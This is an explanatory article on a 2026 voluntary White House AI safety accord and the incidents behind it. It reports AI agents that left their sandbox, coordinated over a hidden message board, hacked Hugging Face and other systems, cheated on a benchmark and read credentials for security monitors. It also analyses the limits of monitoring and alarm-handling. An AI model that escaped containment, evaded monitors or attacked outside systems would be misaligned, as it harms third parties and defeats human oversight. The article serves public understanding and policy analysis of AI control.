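# The Trump administration's 2026 self-oversight agreement with AI companies (the White House Accord on Super Intelligence)

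## The events that led to the agreement

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to keep controls on their most powerful models, check those controls themselves, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent committee of directors review the findings. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises.

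Under self-oversight, companies set, run and check their own safeguards, and no regulator can compel them. Trump used the less neutral term "self-policing". The White House chose this approach after a summer in which AI systems being tested at OpenAI broke into another company, and after a month in which several industry leaders asked for a slower pace.

The accord is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies increasingly run these models as AI agents, which use software and networks to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend. A misaligned model need not be malicious or bad at its job. For example, a model is misaligned if it earns full marks by stealing the answer sheet when its developers wanted to know whether it could solve the problems. Something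 close to this happened in July. An audit is an examination by people who did not do the work, and an AI auditor would examine whether a company's safeguards function.

### The Hugging Face hack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a technical report, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI's agents got into the platform.

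OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, traces the test to a paper of 11 May by researchers at Berkeley and other institutions. The test has 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software, and the best model in that paper solved 157 of them. To see the full extent of its models' abilities, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to contain them and, in this case, had no internet access.

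Containment had been failing for weeks before the test. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on one of OpenAI's internal software servers. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. Agents that were meant to work separately came to use the server as a message board, where they shared discoveries, including ways of getting online. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the server to fail. The security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the security hole they knew about and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

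The agents then looked for answers elsewhere. On 9 July an agent got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. Between 10 and 12 July agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. From 13 to 19 July the agents worked on OpenAI's own network again and eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster.

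Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but, as Willison notes, not which model was behind them. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July. The alarm came three days after the victim's disclosure, which raises doubts about any scheme that relies on developers to monitor their own models.

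OpenAI at first called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. He also called the episode "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported concern across the AI world within a day of the disclosure.

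In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it keeps updating, OpenAI says it first understood the hack mainly as a security problem but came to see misalignment behind it as the investigation went on: the models had resorted to illegitimate strategies for solving hard tasks. As evidence, the August account reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the hack. The agents seldom gave up, and those that caused most of the damage were using very large amounts of computation to reason.

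The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Most already had the right answer, which they had got by cheating. Some had read online that the graders would also check how an agent reached its answer, so they kept up the attack for days to find a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that some researchers object to the word "rogue" because the agents were pursuing a goal that humans had set. That is a fair objection to the word, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack an outside company, and some agents went ahead after reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot" and said that other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, would soon be as capable. It quarantined the research model and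 delayed its largest training runs. The hack has also led to a class-action lawsuit.

### The call for a slower pace

By early September, senior people in the industry were saying publicly that development was going too fast. In *Pacing consensus*, a blog post of 6 September, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

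Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry a few days later and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote on 11 September that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped, because stopping would let less careful people take their place and continuing might mean taking part in enormous harm.

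On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that made the slowdown a national story. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though not halt, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Progress would still seem fast, according to the essay. In Amodei's view, an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Amodei had also grown more worried about AI that helps to build the next generation of AI, and pointed to the Hugging Face hack.

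The plan had three parts, which ABC News sets out:

- Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", down to desks, badges and laptops, so that they could watch its safety practices from within.
- The US government would, if necessary, waive antitrust law so that competitors could agree on safety standards and coordinate their pace.
- The United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies, for example, did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

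Anthropic said it would carry out the first part, which it could do alone. The other two parts, which most directly affect the speed of AI development, needed government involvement. A company that slows down by itself loses ground to its rivals, which is the problem Benton described.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly committed to the embedded evaluators, and Musk wrote on X that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg did not join them and had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, according to *Read the deal*, the Associated Press account of the signing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). So the companies that met Trump at the end of the month disagreed about whether they were moving too fast. Both camps could sign an agreement about controls and audits because it did not commit any company to a pace of development.

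Critics outside the industry asked why Amodei should be the one to propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader in a race has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, and the argument for slowing down may still be right, but this interest is a reason not to let the companies set the terms. The same objection applies to the accord that followed less than two weeks later.

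### The disclosures of late September

On 16 September OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for investigating and disclosing misalignment, with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct by its models over the previous six months. After these reports, the Hugging Face hack in July could no longer be treated as an isolated event. Meanwhile, OpenAI staff were reviewing the records of past tests and training runs, working backward month by month from the hack.

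OpenAI notified dozens of outside organizations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases its models might have got past an organization's security controls or disrupted an online service. In others they had posted what the company called "agent spam" on websites, and somebody had to clean it up. On 25 September OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, but in 53 cases agents had uploaded users' pictures to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. OpenAI had the hosts remove most of them. In August the company had said that the July events did not affect customer data, but that statement covered only the hack. The wider search found a harm to users that the first investigation had not reported.

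Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists incidents reported during the same days: a breach of an Australian government website and attempts to hack other sites, some of them belonging to the US government. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards and alignment. Altman conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

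On 26 September, Mills reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, the largest number reported that month. In each, a frontier model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as evading a safeguard, leaving its sandbox or trying to get around a monitor. Some incidents had happened in internal tests and others in the real world.

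That figure came from unnamed sources, not from either company, and it combines successful evasions, failed ones, and tests in which staff deliberately provoked a model to misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. The volume of testing also explains part of the total. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a rate of 1% across a million runs would produce 10,000 incidents. Anthropic had just reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. The company stressed that these tests were adversarial and that the model could not complete the task any other way.

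The "tens of thousands" of incidents were not all as serious as the July Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI still ranks as the most severe case it has found. Some people at the company regarded the hack as a one-off, caused by an unreleased model and an unusual test. Other executives and safety researchers told Mills they had limited confidence that anyone could prevent all such behavior, because a persistent agent may find a route that no human thought to block. Probably more important for the accord, the number shows that misbehavior by agents had become routine at the leading companies and that the public was learning of it late and piecemeal.

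On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, while the executives were in Washington, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Public opinion and the midterm elections

The White House had its own reasons to act before the end of autumn. The midterm elections, which decide control of Congress, were on 3 November, five weeks after the signing. Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation. Data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models, had made the AI industry a local issue in much of the country.

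Most Americans opposed having AI data centers built near them. In a Gallup poll reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published on 13 May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area, and 48% of Americans strongly opposed one. An Economist/YouGov poll from 28 to 31 August, reported in *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (YouGov, 2026), had similar results. In that poll, 51% of Americans called the construction of new data centers a bad thing for the country and 20% called it a good thing. Local opposition was slightly lower than in the Gallup poll, but this does not show that opposition had fallen, because the polls came from different pollsters. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that tracked opinion over time, found that opposition to local construction had jumped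 since December.

The opposition crossed party lines. A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, with the University of Chicago's energy institute, found Americans more worried about AI's environmental impact than a year earlier. PBS News covered the poll on 16 September in *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. Many Americans in the Navigator survey trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers, according to Boudreau's summary of 17 September, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026).

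In the same survey, only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December, but far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs. A majority said they used AI at least once a day, even as their opinion of it fell. The complaints about data centers were largely about energy and water, so the polls are better evidence of anger over construction than of fear that an agent will escape its sandbox. Most people wanted construction to slow down or stop, which is a different demand from Amodei's.

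Trump had to answer both at once, and he had a large stake in the industry's success. Spending on data centers and their equipment had sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market, as Rugaber and colleagues observe, and the gains went to the investment accounts of higher-income Americans, who did not necessarily live near the data centers. Trump said at the signing that the executives had agreed to ease local opposition, with more money for schools or steps to lower energy costs. He predicted that data centers would become "very popular" and suggested that they would have to go overseas if they did not.

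Trump had largely ruled out restrictions on AI before the accord. Days after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he described AI as a contest with China that had no second place. On the morning of 29 September, a few hours before the accord, he promised that the government would not limit the technology's development or support calls for "guardrails". The agreement signed that afternoon would therefore have to consist of commitments the companies were willing to make without being forced.

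## What was signed on 29 September 2026

Trump met the executives over a closed-door lunch at the White House, with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Afterward he led them onto the driveway with House Speaker Mike Johnson. He took questions for about half an hour while the executives stood behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's coverage, places the signing in the East Room.

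The reporters on the driveway had no document to read. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) wrote that afternoon in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the scope and enforcement of the agreement were still unclear. When Axios asked for comment, the White House replied "Turn on TRUTH notifications", a reference to Truth Social, Trump's social media site. Trump posted the accord there later that day.

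The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures, so Basu calls it a one-page pact, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages. The Indian news agency ANI gave the fullest account of the wording. Its report appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which covers the text from the preamble to the last sentence, and in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which puts the commitments in quotation marks.

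### The title and the renaming of AI

"Super intelligence" in the accord's title refers to AI in general, because that is Trump's preferred name for it, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The commitments concern frontier models, which the companies are already training and selling, so the subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the contents better.

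On the same day, Trump signed a separate executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies are to use the phrase or "SI" in correspondence, reports and websites. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence".

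The order's rationale for the change of name is that improving capabilities represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump had earlier said that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake" (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)). He also called on Congress to write the new name into law. The White House web page *Lead the World in SI* now refers to "America's SI Action Plan", which the administration published in 2025 as an AI plan.

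The order is addressed to federal agencies and adds nothing to what the companies promised. It makes official documents harder to read, because the same two words can now mean either a chatbot that helps with passport applications or the hypothetical machine that safety researchers worry about.

### The wording, clause by clause

The preamble gives the aim as "a positive future for the American people and the world". It makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public, and it gives the government no share of that responsibility. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have robust processes for making sure the technology behaves as intended and for resolving problems promptly.

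Four commitments follow, which the accord calls "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company will put internal controls in place to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that any problems get fixed.
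3. Each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will make a separate assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. Each company will designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee will oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed.

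The line about hacking is the most specific in the document. Mascellino connects it to disclosures by three signatories. Besides OpenAI's incidents, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

One trade report mistakenly printed the line as "in intended ways", which would reverse its meaning. The Reuters story in The Straits Times, based on the copy Trump posted, has "unintended", as do ANI and TechSpot.

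The correct wording still doesn't make clear whose intentions count. OpenAI's models were supposed to be hacking in July, but nobody intended them to target Hugging Face. The qualifier is reasonable, because a flat ban on hacking would have ruled out such tests, which companies need to find out how dangerous a model is. But the qualifier seems to make the developer's intention the standard, and the sentence doesn't mention the owner of the system that a model breaks into.

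The phrase "during training and deployment" presents a smaller difficulty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and a lawyer could argue that testing is neither training nor deployment. But the promise about hacking does not depend on the stage a model has reached, and it would be perverse to interpret it as excluding testing, given the events that led to the accord.

After the four commitments, the accord states that the layers should give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. The accord therefore leaves much of its technical content for the companies to write later.

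In the closing passage, the signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote this as "laws and regulations", but ANI and Basu both have "or". Neither version commits anyone to supporting a bill, because the statement is qualified by "may" and "over time".

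In the final sentence, the companies say they are committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies". This is probably the strongest sentence in the document, because under it a company cannot justify dropping its external auditor, for example, by saying that a competitor did so first or that Congress never passed a law.

The accord does not mention China, though Trump talked about it at length that day. The closest the text comes to foreign policy is the phrase "the American people and the world". The accord does not repeal or suspend any rule or prevent new ones, so it is not deregulation. As Mascellino notes, it also creates no new regulatory requirements. A president and six companies could not cancel an existing statute by signing a page anyway. Trump's promise that morning not to support "guardrails" was a statement of policy, and it would have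 stood without the accord.

### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president, although several reports described all the signers as chief executives. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent part of the day giving the keynote at the company's developer conference. In a television interview, he said that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model, though nothing in the accord required that.

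Trump also signed, "as president" in his words, although all four commitments are for companies to carry out. Johnson helped announce the accord but did not sign it. Nobody signed for Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop large models, or for any foreign developer.

Some of the signatories had financial ties to the president. Brockman and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a Trump-aligned political action committee, according to federal records cited by Reuters. Google, SpaceX and Meta were among the listed sponsors of that morning's launch of America.gov, the government's new chatbot. Trump was therefore agreeing on terms of oversight with people who help pay for his politics and his events, though this doesn't prove that the companies bought a lenient agreement.

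Unlike the other five companies, Nvidia mainly designs the chips that other companies use to train and run their models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists it among the companies at a White House meeting in early August that produced an earlier voluntary framework for frontier models. Nvidia also trains its own models, but the accord does not settle whether these count as frontier models. If they do, Nvidia has promised to apply all four layers to them; otherwise, the commitments currently require nothing of it.

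The accord has no consequences for the chip business. Nvidia did not promise to check what its customers do with its chips, or to stop supplying a company that neglects its own controls. It does gain a place at the regular meetings, where it can help write safety standards for its customers. Those customers would presumably need fewer chips if they trained more slowly, so Nvidia has a commercial interest in what the standards require.

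### What the text leaves open

The accord is short enough to check for each of the things that a binding safety rule would normally contain.

| Matter | Closest wording in the accord | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "frontier models" | A definition by computing power or ability; a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model |
| Deadline | Companies should resolve problems promptly | A date for hiring the external auditor or forming the board committee; how often audits take place |
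| Audit standard | Controls are "operating as intended" | Any outside measure of whether the controls are good enough |
| Choice of auditor | "independent" | A test of independence; limits on who selects and pays the auditor |
| Publication | Reports go to the board committee | A duty to show findings to the public, customers or the government |
| Incident reporting | Companies fix the problems they identify | A duty to tell anyone outside the company, including the victim |
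| Penalties | None | Any consequence for breaking a promise |

TechSpot pointed out three of these gaps the day after the signing: companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, do not have to publish the findings, and face no repercussions for failing to comply.

The lack of a duty to report incidents may matter most, given what had happened over the summer. If OpenAI had noticed the July intrusion before Hugging Face did, the accord would have required it to fix its controls and inform its board committee, but not to tell Hugging Face. The accord leaves that decision to the company. Other laws or contracts might require a company to give notice, and OpenAI did notify dozens of organizations in September without the accord.

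The companies agreed to watch their models and repair controls that fail, but they did not promise to slow down or to pause training if a repair proves impossible.

Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised them before. How much the accord changes depends on the company. One that already had an outside evaluator and an independent board committee could sign without changing anything, while one with neither might have to create two of the four layers. Because the text sets no start date and requires no public report, outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have to change.

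A defender of the accord could reply that detailed rules go out of date quickly in this field and that six rivals would not have agreed on them at a lunch meeting. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that innovation includes better safety methods.

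That is a reasonable argument for leaving out technical standards, but a much weaker one for the other gaps. A deadline for appointing an auditor, or a duty to warn the victim of a hack, would not go out of date as models improve.

### How the signers described it

Trump made the largest claims for the accord, calling it "almost like a constitution, in a way" and "a form of protection". He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw in the industry. He also called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that no court or agency enforces it. He told reporters that the companies themselves would be at stake if something went wrong, so "they're really going to be policing each other".

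The text does not support that last description. Each company checks itself and hires its own external auditor. No company gets to inspect another, and their only joint activity is meeting to discuss standards. Rivals may well still watch each other closely for commercial reasons.

Johnson's description was more modest and mostly more accurate. He called the accord "a statement of principles" and said the commitments were voluntary. He also said the leaders would be providing "oversight and transparency", but the text offers the public no transparency and only expresses the hope that the four layers will inspire confidence.

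Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward from the group to speak. Zuckerberg listed the internal controls and layers of auditing, and said that the leaders had drafted the principles, according to Scribner and colleagues. If so, the people who must keep these promises also wrote them, which would explain why so little in the text could be awkward for a company. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a way to assure Americans that they could trust the technology. Huang made a similar point: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

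Amodei was the most guarded. "The technology has very real risks", he told reporters, adding that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". Accounts differ on who called the accord "a start". Basu attributes the phrase to Amodei, which fits his remark that the mechanism was still under discussion. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) also quotes him saying, more hopefully, that if the companies and the president do this right, "we can win safely".

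David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president in a post on X that described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The document gives some support to both Sacks's reading and Amodei's. Its preamble places responsibility on the companies, as Sacks said, but its promise of regular meetings and its remark about future laws suggest that more work remains.

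Trump also mentioned two plans on the driveway that the accord does not provide for. He said he was considering a board of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and expected to name an official to lead AI policy within days.

### The promises about data centers

The data center promises were also only spoken. When a reporter asked whether Trump's support for data centers could hurt Republicans in the midterms, he said the technology companies would make communities "happy" about construction. He called the companies "big, powerful, very rich, very smart" and promised "massive contributions" from them to the places where they build.

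Trump gave no amounts or dates for the help with schools and energy costs, and did not say which company would pay for what. Without those details, nobody can check whether the promise is kept, and a town that gets nothing has no document to cite. He also told opponents of the buildings that the only reason to refuse one was a wish to "end up being backwards and poor".

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September had found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The accord at least responded to the first concern. Trump offered nothing to people who wanted a slowdown, and at the same appearance he called for data centers to be built faster.

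## Monitoring and internal control inside the companies

Two of the accord's four layers, the controls on a model and the team that checks those controls, operate entirely within each company. External auditors and directors depend heavily on both, because much of what they see will be records from the company's own systems.

There is a practical case for starting oversight inside the companies. Duball reports that Trump told reporters the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. A company's engineers already have the logs and test results and can switch a model off, but they work for managers who have a release date to meet.

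### What the companies monitor

The accord's phrase "capabilities and alignment" covers two different measurements. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and alignment tests measure what it tends to do when its instructions don't cover every case. A model might be able to hack into a bank but never attempt it, while a much weaker model might try repeatedly and fail.

Engineers test a model's capabilities by setting it hard tasks, often with its safeguards lowered, and comparing the results with a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main set of rules on severe risks, sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards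 during development.

OpenAI had to apply the higher threshold in August to a model called Astra, which played no part in the Hugging Face hack. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", based on a few days of tests and the judgment of experts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this more firmly, as a finding that Astra presented a critical risk. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept many projects involving Astra on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

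The accord also names biosecurity and chemical threats. The main worry with these is that someone will use the model to help make a weapon, so a company has to monitor users' requests as well as what the model does by itself.

Alignment monitoring runs continuously. It covers the agent's actions, the traffic on the network, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. No staff could read all of this, so OpenAI increasingly uses other AI models to do it. When the monitor finds something suspicious, it can block the action or page a person. According to Fortune, OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing required for parts of its training. That increase is large enough to give a team in a hurry a reason to ask for an exemption.

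Before July, OpenAI's monitors read the chains of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most of the coding that agents did inside the company, but OpenAI admits that they did not run on the tests that led to the hack. OpenAI later measured the effect of the safeguards on its public products and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test more than a hundredfold.

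OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because researchers improved their monitoring methods during the investigation using what they had learned about these agents, and they will not have such knowledge before the next incident.

Agents can also target the monitoring itself. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in July agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's monitoring still raised the alarm on 19 July. But an agent with the right credentials might disable a monitor, so a company has to protect its monitors from the models they watch.

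### A worked example of the alarms

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Of the 10 harmful sessions, the monitor flags 9 and misses 1.
- Of the 999,990 harmless sessions, it flags about 1,000.
- The staff receive about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real.

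Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of sessions. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the day's alarms take about 252 hours, which would occupy 32 people for eight hours each, weekends included. A team of 8 could investigate 256 alarms and would find two or three of the 9 real ones if it chose them at random. The company could accurately say that its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions, even though its staff found fewer than a quarter of them.

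With a team that small, the company might do better with a less sensitive monitor, such as one that catches only 70% of harmful sessions but wrongly flags just 0.05% of the others.

| Invented example, per day | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,009 | 507 |
| Real alarms | 9 | 7 |
| Harmful sessions found by 32 reviewers | 9 | 7 |
| Harmful sessions found by 8 reviewers | About 2.3 | About 3.5 |

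A better monitor helps only if the company hires enough people to respond to its alerts. An accord that requires monitoring but doesn't address staffing therefore leaves out much of what determines whether the monitoring works.

Real reviewers would do somewhat better than these. They would start with the alarms that look worst, and a second AI model could sort the alarms beforehand. Harmful sessions also come in clusters. The July agents kept going for days and left messages for each other, so a monitor would have had many chances to notice them. But 15 minutes is not long to work out what an agent has been doing across dozens of servers.

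Monitoring teams need the authority to act on alarms as well as the capacity to investigate them. On 27 June, about two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network. Sabin reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

The staff had found out what the agents were doing, so they seem to have misjudged how much it mattered. False alarms probably don't explain this bad decision, but they may explain others. When more than 99% of alarms are false, someone who dismisses every one is almost always right, and halting a test usually delays colleagues for nothing.

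OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is an improvement because responders who are unsure should now stop the activity, but it depends on severe alerts being rare. At the invented company, an alarm arrives every 86 seconds, so about 21 more would arrive during the 30 minutes allowed for the first.

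OpenAI eventually wants the most serious alerts to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. For single sessions, this could cause little disruption. If the invented company ended every session its monitor flagged, it would interrupt only one harmless session in a thousand. Stopping a large training run is far more expensive, and an engineer is likely to need a senior manager's backing to do it.

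### The team that checks the monitors

Layer two requires each company to "empower" a team to check the controls, but the accord does not specify how the team should do so. At a minimum, the team would need a list of the tests and training runs the monitors cover, a record of every alarm and what staff did about it, and the warnings colleagues have raised. It would then have to list the faults, with somebody responsible for fixing each one.

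The team also has to look for harmful sessions that the monitors missed, such as the tenth one at the invented company, because these set off no alarm. The team could search a sample of sessions that the monitor passed as harmless. It could also plant sessions that it knows to be harmful, count how many the monitor flags and time the response. OpenAI did the same kind of work belatedly when it searched its old records.

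"Empower" could mean anything from permission to read the logs to the power to stop a training run. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews whether safeguards are good enough and can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

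A safety group that can only make recommendations has the least influence when executives are under pressure to release a model, which is also when its advice matters most. A company could defend this arrangement by arguing that somebody has to weigh safety against everything else, and that executives answer for the result.

One of the obvious candidates for the job was OpenAI's preparedness team, to which the framework had belonged. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company dissolved the team in July and described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. Other staff may have taken over the team's work. By the day of the signing, Altman had put off the listing until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports.

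### What the accord adds to existing rules

OpenAI is the clearest case for comparing the accord with what a signatory already had in place, because it has published both its rules and a long account of how they failed. Its Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) also published a governance framework that explains how its practices match new requirements in California and the European Union.

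Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company draws on model tests, outside research, experts, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents, which is a fuller list than anything in the accord. But the accord is firmer in committing companies to monitoring during both training and deployment, whereas the framework provides only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

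OpenAI had announced bigger changes before the signing. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. It was also adding monitoring throughout development and introducing safeguards earlier. OpenAI said the changes were not just a reaction to the hack.

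| Control | OpenAI before the hack | OpenAI's changes by late August 2026 | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | High and Critical thresholds | Rewriting the framework that contains them | Companies monitor capabilities; no thresholds |
| Reading chains of thought | Many large training runs and most internal coding; not the July tests | All training and tests in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools | Companies monitor alignment; no method or coverage specified |
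| Response to an alarm | On-call staff let a test continue after the June alert | Pause for the most severe alerts unless staff clear them within 30 minutes | Companies fix problems; no time limit |
| Power to stop a run | Rules that OpenAI later judged too unclear | Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | An "empowered" internal team; powers undefined |
| Final decision on safeguards | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No change announced | Not assigned to anyone |

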